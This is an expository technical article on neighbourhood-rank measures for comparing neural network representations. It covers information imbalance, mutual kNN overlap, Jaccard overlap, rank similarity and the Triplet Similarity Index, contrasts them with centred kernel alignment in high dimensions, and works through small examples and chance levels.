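# Neighbourhood-rank similarity between neural representations, and how it compares with centred kernel alignment in high dimensions

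## How the internal representations of two networks can be compared

Neighbourhood-rank similarity is a family of measures for comparing the internal representations of two neural networks. A researcher gives both networks the same inputs, finds which inputs lie close together in each network's internal space, and scores how closely the results match. The measures use only the order of the distances, such as whether an image of a dog is the nearest, second nearest or fortieth nearest input to an image of a cat. The best-known alternative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), also uses the sizes of the similarities. Several research groups have come to prefer neighbour ranks to CKA when the internal spaces have thousands of dimensions.

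Neuroscientists compare internal representations to check computational models against brain recordings, and machine-learning researchers do so to learn how training and architecture shape what a network learns (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026, *Centered Kernel Distance*). Comparing outputs alone would not be enough. Two networks can produce similar outputs from different internal states, and similar internal states can still lead to different outputs (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*).

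### From activations to neighbour ranks

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer contains a number of units, or neurons, and each unit outputs one number for the input at hand, its activation. Written out as a list, the activations of all d units in a layer form a vector with d entries, and this vector is the network's representation of that input at that layer. A researcher who runs n inputs through the network and stacks the vectors gets an n-by-d matrix, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. (Language models call for one more choice. A sentence enters the model as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own vector. The researcher can keep only the last token's vector, average the vectors, or join them end to end.)

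The columns of this matrix do not correspond to the columns of a second network's matrix. The two matrices often have different numbers of columns, since a small language model may have 768 dimensions per token and a very large one more than 7,000. Even if the two networks share a design, column 12 of one has no special relation to column 12 of the other, because the numbering of units is arbitrary. Swapping two units in a layer, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, does not change what the network computes.

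Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a comparison should also ignore rotations of the axes. If the initial weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, inserting a fixed rotation of the activations does not change the distribution of possible training runs, so the network's final orientation is a matter of chance. Oskin's (2026) results in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* fit this argument. Oskin trained 12-layer language models that differed only in their random seed and aligned two of them by their read-outs, the directions that yield the final prediction. The frames of their intermediate concepts were about 90° apart, no closer than unrelated frames would be. Unlike ordinary layers, some representations have axes with known meanings. Klabunde and colleagues mention word embeddings whose axes run between opposites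 such as "bright" and "dark", where a rotation would destroy the meaning.

We can avoid these problems by comparing relations between inputs. Within each network separately, we measure how similar input i is to input j for every pair, which gives an n-by-n matrix whatever the width of the layer. Neuroscientists already used this approach, called representational similarity analysis, to compare brain areas, individuals and even species, and Kornblith and colleagues based their method for neural networks on the same idea.

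Two such matrices matter here. The distance matrix holds the straight-line distance between every two rows of the activation matrix X. The matrix of inner products, G = XXᵀ, holds for every two rows the sum of the products of their matching entries, which is large when both vectors are long and point the same way. The distances follow from the inner products:

$$\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 = G_{ii} + G_{jj} - 2G_{ij}$$

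Rotating the space, reflecting it or renumbering the units changes neither matrix. Shifting every point by the same amount changes the inner products but not the distances, so CKA first centres the data by subtracting each unit's average.

Row i must refer to the same thing in both networks, so the n items are paired inputs. They can be identical (the same photograph for two vision models) or matched, such as an image and its caption, or a sentence and its translation. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, used between 1,000 and 3,000 pairs of sentences from novels, with one sentence in English and the other in a language such as Italian or Hungarian. When they shuffled the sentences in one language, so that the pairs were no longer translations of each other, the representations no longer carried any information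 about each other at any layer.

To compute ranks, one then sorts the other items by their distance from each item i, nearest first, as Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021) do in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*. The position of item j in that order is its neighbour rank relative to i, so the nearest item has rank 1.

A small case shows what happens along the way. Take four pictures: a cat, a dog, a car and a lorry. Network A has two units in the layer of interest and maps the pictures, in that order, to (0, 0), (0, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 4). Network B has three units and maps them to (0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0), (2, 3, 6) and (2, 4, 4). The coordinates have nothing to do with each other. The distances from the cat, though, can go side by side:

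| From the cat to the | Distance in A | Rank in A | Distance in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| car | 3 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| lorry | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

In both networks the dog is the cat's nearest neighbour, but the two vehicles are ranked in opposite orders. The difference is greater when starting from the car, whose nearest neighbour is the cat in A (distance 3) and the lorry in B (about 2.2). Multiplying all of B's coordinates by ten would make every distance in B ten times larger but leave every rank unchanged. Unlike the distance between two pictures, their rank can also depend on which one you start from. In A the car is the lorry's nearest neighbour, but the lorry is only the car's third nearest.

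Ranking the distances discards their sizes. The lorry and the car are at distances 3 and 5 from the cat in A, and 6 and 7 in B, but the ranks record both gaps as a single step. Two networks can therefore agree on which items are neighbours (relational agreement) without agreeing on how far apart the items are (metric agreement).

### What "high-dimensional" can mean

In the simplest sense, "high dimensions" means that d is large. Layers in current language models have thousands of units. The Llama 3 model that Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) examined in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* has 4,096 per layer, and DeepSeek-V3, which Acevedo and colleagues studied, has 7,168. Joining the vectors of several tokens end to end makes d larger still. Acevedo and colleagues did this with 20 tokens for part of their work, which gave 143,360 dimensions per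 sentence.

Statisticians usually call data high-dimensional when the number of dimensions, d, is large relative to the number of inputs, n. By that standard, 143,360 dimensions with at most 3,000 sentence pairs is an extreme case, with more than 47 dimensions for every input. A wide layer need not be high-dimensional in this sense. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) uses 25,000 inputs to compare representations of 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions, and rightly describes this as the low-dimensional regime. Brain imaging tends to produce far more measured features than there are stimuli. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) covers both regimes by keeping n at 1,024 for random data and varying the number of features from 10 to 250,000.

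The ratio matters because n points in a space of n or more dimensions can be linearly independent. Some invertible linear map will then carry them onto any other n linearly independent vectors in a space of the same dimension. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a similarity index invariant to invertible linear maps must therefore give the same score to every such representation, whatever the network has learned. An index invariant only to rotations avoids this problem because rotations are a much smaller class of maps.

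Both of these meanings count units. A layer with 7,000 units may nevertheless vary mostly along a few directions, and the effective dimension is a way to say how few. One centres the activations and computes their covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … give the variance along each of its principal directions. The effective dimension is then the participation ratio of the eigenvalues:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

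If m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is m. Chun and colleagues call it a soft count because one extra, tiny eigenvalue raises the rank of the matrix by one but hardly changes the participation ratio.

Two layers with 7,000 units each can have very different effective dimensions. If every direction in a layer has a variance of 1, the square of the sum of the eigenvalues is 7,000², the sum of their squares is 7,000, and the effective dimension is 7,000. If the variances instead fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/7,000, the eigenvalues add up to about 9.43 and their squares to about 1.645, so the effective dimension is 9.43² / 1.645, or roughly 54. Doubling this second layer to 14,000 units would only raise its effective dimension to about 62.

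(It would be wrong to conclude that the other 6,946 directions in that layer are noise. The leading 54 hold just under half of the variance. Chun and colleagues cite a figure of 70–80% as typical for real data, which still leaves a fair amount in the tail.)

Trained networks look more like the second layer than the first. In the 768-dimensional models that Oskin trained, the effective dimension drops to roughly ten in the middle of the network and climbs to seventy or more at the last layer. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, varied the width of the feed-forward layers in language models of 70 to 250 million parameters. The participation ratio rose roughly as the width to the power 0.4 to 0.6, with a lot of scatter. On that trend, doubling the width raises the effective dimension by only a third to a half, and Jha and Reagen conclude that extra width mostly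 adds directions with little variance. The exponents may well differ in larger models.

Such numbers depend on n, the number of inputs, because the usual estimate of the participation ratio is too low when inputs are few. Chun and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the reciprocal of this estimate is about 1/n plus the reciprocal of the true value, with a further term if the researcher has recorded only some of the units (common with brains, unnecessary with artificial networks). A layer whose true effective dimension is 500 would therefore appear to have about 250 when measured with 500 inputs. Their Llama 3 example had 483 sentences per language. They offer an estimator that removes most of this bias. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the participation ratio also governs part of the error in CKA estimates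 from a sample of neurons.

### How the present measures came about

Early comparisons of networks relied on canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in two datasets that correlate most strongly. Raghu and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in 2017, and Morcos and colleagues refined it in 2018. Kornblith and colleagues argued against it in 2019, partly with the theorem above, and proposed CKA, which compares the two centred matrices of inner products. The information imbalance, which is based on how each item's nearest neighbour in one space ranks among its neighbours in the other, was developed separately from this work. Glielmo and colleagues introduced it in 2021, and published it in a journal the following year, as a way to pick out informative features in databases. They tried it on Covid-19 policies and on descriptions of atomic structures. Mutual kNN overlap,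 the share of each item's k nearest neighbours that two spaces have in common, has several older relatives. Its current popularity is due to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024).

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes that neural networks trained with different objectives and on different data, even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues expect the agreement to increase as models grow and as their data and tasks become more varied.

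Much of the later evidence on similarity measures comes from attempts to test this. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeats the comparison of images and captions with up to a million pairs instead of about a thousand, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examines it with scores calibrated against chance. There is also some doubt about what the original measurements showed. Under the 2024 argument's idealised assumptions, networks end up with the same inner products, apart from a constant, and therefore the same distances. Mutual kNN overlap measures only which points are neighbours, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) observes, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that the trend with model capacity weakens as the test requires closer agreement on distances.

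Huh and colleagues chose neighbours over CKA because CKA had shown only "a very weak trend", even between models of the same kind. Acevedo and colleagues had nearly the opposite problem, because CKA was very high in the early layers for their 143,360-dimensional sentence representations, while both neighbour measures were low. They suspect an artefact of the extreme dimension. These are separate faults, and correcting one need not help with the other. Do neighbour ranks outperform CKA in high dimensions? If they do, is it because d is large, because n is small or because the effective dimension is high? How much of the advantage is left once CKA has been properly corrected?

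## Measures built on nearest-neighbour ranks

All the measures in the family start from two tables of neighbour ranks, one for each network. Row i of each table holds the ranks of the other items by closeness to item i. The measures differ in which ranks they use and how they combine them.

Five items on a line, a, b, c, d and e, are enough to show the differences. In space A they lie at 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15. In space B they lie at 0, 1, 7, 3 and 15, so c and d have traded places.

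| Item | Neighbours in A, nearest first | Neighbours in B, nearest first | Rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c, d, e | b, d, c, e | 1 |
| b | a, c, d, e | a, d, c, e | 1 |
| c | b, a, d, e | d, b, a, e | 2 |
| d | c, b, a, e | b, a, c, e | 3 |
| e | d, c, b, a | c, d, b, a | 2 |

### The information imbalance

The information imbalance of Glielmo and colleagues needs only the last column. One finds each item's nearest neighbour in A, looks up that neighbour's rank in B, averages over all the items and multiplies by 2/n. *Do Machine-Learning Atomic Descriptors and Order Parameters Tell the Same Story?* (2022) writes this out as a sum, where $r^A_{ij}$ is the rank of item j relative to item i in space A:

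$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{n^2} \sum_{i,j:\; r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij}$$

The condition under the sum selects one j for each i, so the sum has n terms. In the example they are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 2. Their average is 1.8, and the imbalance is 2 × 1.8 / 5 = 0.72.

Ranks run from 1 to n − 1, so an item picked at random has an average rank of n/2, which the factor 2/n scales to a score of 1. If every nearest neighbour in A is also the nearest in B, the score is 2/n, which is close to 0 unless the dataset is small. With only five items, the lowest possible score is 0.4, so 0.72 is roughly midway between perfect prediction and none.

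Glielmo and colleagues obtain the formula as an estimate of a limit. Let $c_A$ be the fraction of the data that lies closer to item i than item j does in space A, and $c_B$ the same fraction in space B. Then

$$\Delta(A \to B) = 2 \, \lim_{t \to 0} \; \operatorname{average}\left(c_B \text{ when } c_A = t\right)$$

For pairs of points that are extremely close in A, the measure averages the fraction of the data that is closer to one point in B than its partner is. In a finite dataset, the closest pairs available are nearest neighbours, and the partner's rank in B divided by n estimates the fraction. Glielmo and colleagues also tried summarising the ranks by the entropy of their distribution instead of their average, and found that the choice made little difference.

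Published versions differ in their constants. Acevedo and colleagues multiply by 2/(n − 1) instead of 2/n, which would turn 0.72 into 0.9. *Maximally informative feature selection using Information Imbalance*, a study of Covid-19 patients, gives the nearest neighbour rank 0 instead of 1, which lowers every score by 2/n. With a thousand items, either change moves the score by at most about 0.002, but with a few dozen it is worth checking which version a paper uses.

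A single neighbour per item is not much to go on, since a little noise can change which item comes first. *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025) notes that the definition extends to k nearest neighbours, and *Causality in Liquid Water as a Hallmark of Emergent Glassy Dynamics* (2026) includes the number of neighbours as a parameter. One averages the B-ranks of each item's k nearest neighbours in A:

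$$\Delta_k(A \to B) = \frac{2}{n^2 k} \sum_{i,j:\; r^A_{ij}\le k} r^B_{ij}$$

The lowest possible score is (k + 1)/n, which rises with k, because the k neighbours can at best have ranks 1 to k in B, with an average of (k + 1)/2. The score reaches this minimum whenever the k nearest neighbours are the same items in both spaces, regardless of their order. At k = 2, the five-item example scores 0.8, compared with a minimum of 0.6.

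(Another variant serves for optimisation. The identity of the nearest neighbour jumps from one item to another as the distances change, so the imbalance has no useful gradient. *Non-parametric Causal Discovery for EU Allowances Returns Through the Information Imbalance* (2025) uses a differentiable version with softmax weights, which are large for close items and tiny for distant ones. One can then adjust the distance in A until it predicts B as well as possible.)

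### Why the imbalance has a direction

In the five-item example, the imbalance from B to A is also 0.72, because swapping c and d again turns B back into A. Usually the imbalance differs between the two directions, and Acevedo and colleagues give the parabola y = x² as a simple example.

Suppose space A contains values of x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and space B contains only their squares. Two items with nearly equal x have nearly equal squares, so an item's nearest neighbour in A is among its few nearest neighbours in B, and Δ(A → B) tends to 0 as n grows.

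Going from B to A is harder. An item at x = 0.5 has a square of 0.25, and its nearest neighbour in B might equally well be at x = 0.501 or x = −0.501. The first is also very close in A, but the second is a full unit away, with about three quarters of all the items closer. Over the whole range of x, an average of two thirds of the items are closer in A than a neighbour of the opposite sign, and almost none are closer than a neighbour of the same sign. Half the neighbours have the opposite sign, so the mean rank is about n/3 and Δ(B → A) is about 2/3. Δ(B → A) stays below 1 because the square still determines the size of x, though not its sign.

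The effect persists when the curve is noisy, as it usually is in real data. Glielmo and colleagues sketch a noisy, curved cloud of points in which one point's nearest neighbour along the y-axis is its seventh nearest along the x-axis, while its nearest neighbour along the x-axis is its 35th nearest along the y-axis. Here y is the more informative coordinate, because one could write x as a function of y but not y as a function of x.

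Acevedo and colleagues tested whether the imbalance detects the direction of information loss. They drew 2,500 random ten-dimensional vectors X and applied a linear map with added noise to produce a second set, Y. The imbalance from X to Y was clearly lower than the imbalance from Y to X, as it should be when Y is a degraded copy. CKA and mutual kNN overlap also fell as the map destroyed more of X, but each has the same value in both directions, so neither could show which set had lost information.

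When a comparison needs a single number, Glielmo and colleagues add the two imbalances and divide by √2. Unrelated spaces then score about 1.41 instead of 1.

### Mutual kNN overlap

Mutual kNN overlap compares sets instead of looking up ranks. Let $N^A_k(i)$ be the set of the k items nearest to item i in A, leaving out i itself, and $N^B_k(i)$ the corresponding set in B. The score is the average fraction that the two sets have in common:

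$$m_k(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N^A_k(i) \cap N^B_k(i)|}{k}$$

In the example at k = 1, items a and b keep their nearest neighbour and the other three do not, so the overlap is 2/5 = 0.4. At k = 2, items a to d each keep one of their two neighbours and e keeps both, so the overlap is 6/10 = 0.6. At k = 3, all the sets agree and the overlap is 1. At k = 4, the overlap would be 1 for any two spaces, because each set would contain all the other items.

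Here, "mutual" means that an item is on another item's neighbour list in both spaces. Elsewhere in machine learning, two items are mutual nearest neighbours if each is on the other's list within one space. Cycle kNN, a different measure from Huh and colleagues, does test for this kind of reciprocity, but across two spaces.

The overlap records whether a neighbour is in the set, but not how far outside it ranks. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 items have the same nearest neighbour in spaces A and B, while the nearest neighbours in A of the other 100 have random ranks in B. The information imbalance is about 0.10 and the overlap at k = 1 is about 0.9. If instead every item's nearest neighbour in A ranks 51st in B, the imbalance is again about 0.10, but the overlap is 0. Both measures are needed to distinguish a few large changes in rank from many small ones.

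Neighbour overlap also loses the direction of the comparison, because the intersection of two sets does not depend on their order. For the parabola, on average half of an item's k nearest neighbours by square have the same sign as the item, and these are also among its k nearest by x. The overlap is therefore about 0.5 in both directions.

The overlap also ignores the order of neighbours within each set, so, as Huh and colleagues point out, {a, b, c} and {c, a, b} count as identical. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) build a counterexample from this in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*. They place two clusters of k items each very far apart and shuffle some of the items within one cluster. The k − 1 nearest neighbours of each item are still the other members of its cluster, so the overlap at k − 1 stays at 1 although the arrangement inside the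 cluster has changed. At k = 1 the same shuffle would lower the score. The choice of k therefore determines how fine a difference the overlap can detect. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 with about 1,000 items.

Some kernel methods have a setting similar to k, a width in units of distance. Tavares, Ayres and Smaragdis (2024), in *Measuring similarity between embedding spaces using induced neighborhood graphs*, argue that k is easier to set. A suitable width depends on the radius of the regions of interest and changes with the scale of the data, whereas rescaling the data does not change a point's k nearest neighbours.

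The researcher first has to choose how to measure nearness. Glielmo and colleagues use straight-line distance, while Klabunde and colleagues use cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, as the default for neighbourhood measures. The choice makes no difference if one first rescales every vector to length 1, as Huh and colleagues do, because both measures then rank the items identically. *Maximally informative feature selection using Information Imbalance* suggests that the choice seldom matters much for nearest neighbours, which tend to change less from one distance measure to another than the spacing of faraway points does.

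Raw inner products are riskier because a few very long vectors can have large inner products with many items and so become "neighbours" of nearly all of them. Soares and colleagues moved 2% of the items in a dataset by larger and larger amounts, and an overlap based on raw inner products eventually fell close to zero, even though the other 98% had not moved. This failure comes from the inner product rather than from neighbour overlap itself, because with straight-line distance an item that moves far away drops out of other items' neighbour lists.

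(The information imbalance and the overlap both work without coordinates. The software package *DADApy* computes the two from distances alone, so one can also apply them to social networks or protein sequences.)

### Jaccard overlap and rank similarity

Several published measures closely resemble mutual kNN overlap, and papers do not always distinguish between them. Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared neighbours by the size of the union of the two neighbour sets instead of by k. Klabunde and colleagues call it k-NN Jaccard similarity, and Tavares and colleagues call their version Nearest Neighbor Graph Similarity. If an item keeps a fraction o of its neighbours, its Jaccard score is o/(2 − o), so an item that keeps one neighbour of two scores 1/3 instead of 1/2. The score for the five-item example at k = 2 drops from 0.6 to 0.47.

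For a single item, overlap and Jaccard always agree on which of two pairs of networks is more similar, but their averages over items can disagree. Suppose one pair of networks shares exactly half of every item's neighbours. Its overlap is 0.5 and its Jaccard score is 0.33. A second pair shares all the neighbours of 48% of the items and none of the neighbours of the rest, so it scores 0.48 on both measures. The first pair is more similar by overlap but less similar by Jaccard. The difference matters when reading Huh and colleagues, who describe their measure in a table as intersection over union, which is the Jaccard formula, but divide by k in their equation.

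Rank similarity, which Klabunde and colleagues attribute to Wang and colleagues, brings back the order within the set. It takes only the K neighbours that item i has in both sets and computes

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K}\;\sum_{j\ \text{shared}} \frac{2}{\left(1+|r^A_{ij}-r^B_{ij}|\right)\left(r^A_{ij}+r^B_{ij}\right)}$$

The first bracket equals 1 when j has the same rank in both spaces and grows with the gap between its ranks. The second bracket gives more weight to close neighbours. The factor in front makes the maximum 1.

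In the example at k = 2, item e has the same two neighbours in both spaces, but in the opposite order. Each neighbour contributes 2/(2 × 3) = 1/3, and dividing their sum by 1 + 1/2 gives e a score of 0.44. Item a scores 1 because its only shared neighbour, b, comes first in both spaces, and the formula leaves out neighbours that appear in only one space. The average over the five items is 0.62.

Klabunde and colleagues warn that rank similarity can be high even when the neighbour sets hardly overlap. If the sets do not overlap at all, the formula gives 0/0 and the researcher has to choose a value. To correct for small overlaps, Wang and colleagues multiplied each item's rank similarity by its Jaccard score. This lowers the score for a from 1 to 1/3 and the average from 0.62 to 0.27.

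Huh and colleagues also tried two variants that are sensitive to order. One counts the edits needed to turn one neighbour list into the other, and the other finds the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both lists. Under the second variant, item e scores only 0.5, and the whole example scores 0.5 instead of 0.6. Both variants are slower to compute than plain overlap.

Second-order cosine similarity, which the survey also covers, uses ranks only to choose which neighbours to look at. It then compares the cosine values themselves, so it belongs with the measures that depend on the sizes of similarities rather than with the rank measures.

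### The Triplet Similarity Index

With the measures above, the researcher chooses a cut-off k and looks at ranks only in relation to it. Soares and colleagues proposed the Triplet Similarity Index (TSI) to use the whole ranking. One picks an item i as the anchor and two other items j and k, and checks whether the same one of the two is closer to i in both spaces. (Here k labels an item, not a number of neighbours.) TSI is the share of all such triplets on which the spaces agree:

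$$\mathrm{TSI}(A,B) = P\left[\operatorname{sign}\left(d_A(i,j)-d_A(i,k)\right) = \operatorname{sign}\left(d_B(i,j)-d_B(i,k)\right)\right]$$

With five items, each anchor has four others, which form six pairs to compare. When the anchor is a, b or e, the two spaces order only the pair (c, d) differently. When the anchor is c, they order (d, a) and (d, b) differently, and when it is d, they order (c, a) and (c, b) differently. The spaces therefore match on 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 5 = 23 of the 30 comparisons, which gives a TSI of 0.77. Two unrelated spaces would match on about half the comparisons.

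TSI is closely related to Kendall's tau (τ), a statistic from 1938 that measures how well two rankings agree. τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order, so it runs from −1 to 1. Soares and colleagues show that if there are no ties, TSI equals the average of (τ + 1)/2 over all anchors.

They also prove that, again without ties, TSI equals 1 exactly when mutual kNN overlap equals 1 at every k from 1 to n − 2. If an item has the same nearest neighbour in both spaces, and the same set of two nearest neighbours, then its second-nearest neighbour must also be the same. Repeating this argument for each larger set fixes the entire order. Conversely, two identical orders have identical sets at every k.

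Below a perfect score the link is looser. Soares and colleagues prove an upper bound:

$$\mathrm{TSI} \le \frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{2}} \sum_{k=1}^{n-2} k \, m_k$$

For the five items, the right-hand side is (1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 1) / 6 = 0.77, which equals TSI because no anchor has three items in completely reversed order. In general, TSI can be lower than the right-hand side.

The weights in this bound grow with k. With 1,000 items they add up to 498,501, of which the ten smallest neighbourhoods together contribute 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55, or about a hundredth of one per cent. Soares and colleagues present TSI as a way to assess neighbourhood agreement at all scales at once. A perfect score does mean agreement at every scale, but nearly all of the value of any lower score comes from comparisons between items far from the anchor.

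A constructed example shows how much this can matter. In representation A, 1,100 items form 100 tight, widely separated clusters of 11. Representation B is the same, except that the items are shuffled at random within each cluster. The overlap is only about 0.1 at k = 1, but it is 1 at k = 10. The information imbalance is about 0.01, because an item's nearest neighbour in A has an average rank of 5.5 out of 1,099 in B. TSI is about 0.995. Here TSI would tell a researcher very little about whether the representations agree on the closest matches, and the overlap at k = 1 would be misleading about the broad layout.

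The Quadruplet Similarity Index (QSI), a companion to TSI, drops the anchor and compares the distance between two items with the distance between two different ones. It can therefore detect some changes that leave the ranks within each row unchanged. Soares and colleagues put four points at 0, 1, D and D + 2, where D is very large, and then move the last point to D + 1. Every item's neighbour order stays the same, so TSI is 1. But the gap between the last two points shrinks from twice the gap between the first two to the same size, and QSI falls to 1/3.

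We can now compare the scores for the five-item example. A high score means agreement for every measure except the information imbalance, where a low score means agreement.

| Measure | Ranks it depends on | Affected by order within the k nearest? | Has a direction? | Five-item score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information imbalance | The nearest item in A, at whatever rank it has in B | Only one neighbour in its basic form | Yes | 0.72 |
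| Mutual kNN overlap | Which items are in each set of k | No | No | 0.40 at k = 1, 0.60 at k = 2 |
| Jaccard overlap | Which items are in each set of k | No | No | 0.40 at k = 1, 0.47 at k = 2 |
| Rank similarity | Ranks of the shared neighbours | Yes | No | 0.62 at k = 2 |
| Triplet Similarity Index | The whole ranking around each item | Yes | No | 0.77 |

### Computing cost

Computing any of these measures exactly requires all the pairwise distances. Each space has n(n − 1)/2 of them, and each takes about d steps to compute, so the work grows as n²d. With 1,000 items, each space has 499,500 distances, which is trivial, but with 50,000 items it has about 1.25 billion.

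Once the distances are computed, the remaining steps take little computation. The information imbalance does not require sorting, since a single pass along row i in A finds the nearest neighbour, and counting the items closer to i in B gives that neighbour's rank. Mutual kNN overlap requires only the k smallest entries in each row. The rows can be processed one at a time, without holding the full table in memory.

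Checking every triplet for TSI would take on the order of n³ steps. Soares and colleagues reduce this to n² log n by adapting a 1966 method that computes Kendall's tau by counting reversed pairs while sorting.

TSI also allows a shortcut that avoids most of the distances. Since it is a plain probability, one can estimate it from a random sample of triplets, each of which needs just two distances in each space. To come within ε of the exact value with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

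$$\left\lceil \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} \right\rceil$$

triplets. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence this is 18,445 triplets, however large the dataset. A dataset of 50,000 items has more than 60 trillion.

The guarantee applies only to the score for the given dataset. Estimating the score for the wider population of inputs also requires enough items, and sampling more triplets from a small dataset cannot make up for having too few. Another bound by Soares and colleagues implies that about 2,200 items are enough to bring TSI within 0.05 of its population value with 95% confidence.

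Mutual kNN overlap cannot be sampled in the same way. A common substitute is to draw batches of perhaps 1,000 items and average the overlap computed within each. But the ten nearest neighbours within a batch of 1,000 are spread over roughly the 500 nearest in a full set of 50,000, so the batch score describes much wider neighbourhoods than the score it is meant to estimate. As a result, when Soares and colleagues used batches of 1,000 to compare an image model before and after training, the error for mutual kNN overlap levelled off as they added batches.

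Neighbourhood overlap is an average over items, so it can be estimated from a random sample of anchors, as long as the full set of candidates is kept. With 50,000 items, sampling 1,000 anchors and finding their neighbours among all 50,000 gives an unbiased estimate with a fiftieth of the computation. The same applies to the information imbalance.

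## What scores of 0 and 1 mean

The two main measures have scales that run in opposite directions. An information imbalance of 0 means full predictability, whereas a mutual kNN overlap of 0 means no shared neighbours. Acevedo and colleagues note this under a graph that shows both measures. In practice, identical spaces have an imbalance slightly above 0, and unrelated spaces have an overlap above 0.

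### Identical and unrelated spaces

Unrelated spaces have an average imbalance of exactly 1, whatever their shapes and numbers of dimensions. For overlap, if we shuffle which item sits where in B and leave A as it is, each of an item's k nearest neighbours in A has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among its k nearest in B. The average overlap at chance is therefore k/(n − 1), as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also proves. With 1,024 items and k = 10, this is just under 0.01. The chance level of Jaccard overlap is about half as high when k is small relative to n. Unlike these chance levels, CKA's rises with the number of dimensions.

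The overlap expected by chance is higher when the dataset is small or k is large. With five items and k = 2, two unrelated arrangements have an average overlap of 0.5, so the 0.6 in the five-item example is barely above chance.

The Triplet Similarity Index's chance level of one half holds for any number of items, any number of dimensions and any distribution, as Soares and colleagues point out. A TSI of 0.8 means that the spaces agree on 80% of comparisons, but they would have agreed on 50% anyway. Ties change the level. If a fraction $t_A$ of the comparisons in A and $t_B$ in B are exact ties, it becomes

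$$t_A t_B + \tfrac12 (1-t_A)(1-t_B)$$

With 20% ties in both spaces, this is 0.36. Ties are rare among ordinary activations but common among binary codes, where the distances are whole numbers.

These chance levels are averages, so a single pair of unrelated spaces will score slightly above or below them. With 1,000 items, the imbalance is typically within about 0.02 of 1, so a score of 1.01 is unremarkable. Del Tatto, Fortunato and colleagues (2023) therefore write in *Robust inference of causality in high-dimensional dynamical processes from the Information Imbalance* that the factor 2/n "statistically confines" the measure between 0 and 1. The true maximum is close to 2, and reaching it would require every item's nearest neighbour in A to be its farthest item in B. TSI can likewise fall below one half, though Soares and colleagues' analysis of one-dimensional data suggests that geometry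 makes extreme cases very rare.

The lowest possible score is 2/n, and its difference from 0 matters when scores are very low. Del Tatto and colleagues used 5,000 simulated runs of coupled chaotic systems, so the minimum was 0.0004. Some of their imbalances were around 0.001, which corresponds to an average rank of about 2.5, compared with 1 for a perfect score.

Other versions of the formula move one or both end points. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) count ranks from 0 and divide by n − 2, which puts the end points at exactly 0 and 1.

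| Measure | Identical spaces | Unrelated spaces, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalance, ranks from 1, factor 2/n | 2/n | 1 |
| Imbalance, ranks from 1, factor 2/(n − 1) | 2/(n − 1) | n/(n − 1) |
| Imbalance, ranks from 0, factor 2/n | 0 | 1 − 2/n |
| Imbalance, ranks from 0, factor 2/(n − 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Mutual kNN overlap | 1 | k/(n − 1) |
| Triplet Similarity Index, no ties | 1 | 1/2 |

### A common scale

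Once we know both end points, we can put any of these measures on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identity, by subtracting the chance level and dividing by the distance from chance to identity. For the imbalance in its usual form this gives

$$S(A \to B) = \frac{1-\Delta(A \to B)}{1-2/n}$$

With k neighbours instead of one, (k + 1)/n replaces 2/n. In the five-item example, the imbalance of 0.72 becomes a similarity of 0.47, and the TSI of 0.77 becomes 0.53. The raw overlap scores of 0.4 at k = 1 and 0.6 at k = 2 both become 0.2.

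This rescaling is only a convention. It treats equal changes in average rank as equally important, so an improvement from rank 100 to rank 51 counts as much as one from rank 50 to rank 1. On a logarithmic scale, the improvement from 50 to 1 would count almost six times as much. Both scales have the same end points, and the data give no reason to prefer either. A score of S = 0.5 also does not mean "half the information".

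Correlated variables help in interpreting values between 0 and 1. Suppose A and B each give one number per item, and the two numbers follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. For a large dataset, the imbalance is the same in both directions and can be calculated exactly. It is 0.90 when ρ = 0.5, 0.52 when ρ = 0.9 and 0.18 when ρ = 0.99. Readers used to correlations may therefore underestimate the strength of a relationship with an imbalance of 0.5.

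### When the overlap looks weak and the imbalance looks strong

Suppose 1,010 items form ten tight, well-separated clusters of 101. Each cluster has the same members in spaces A and B, but the items within it are ordered independently in the two spaces.

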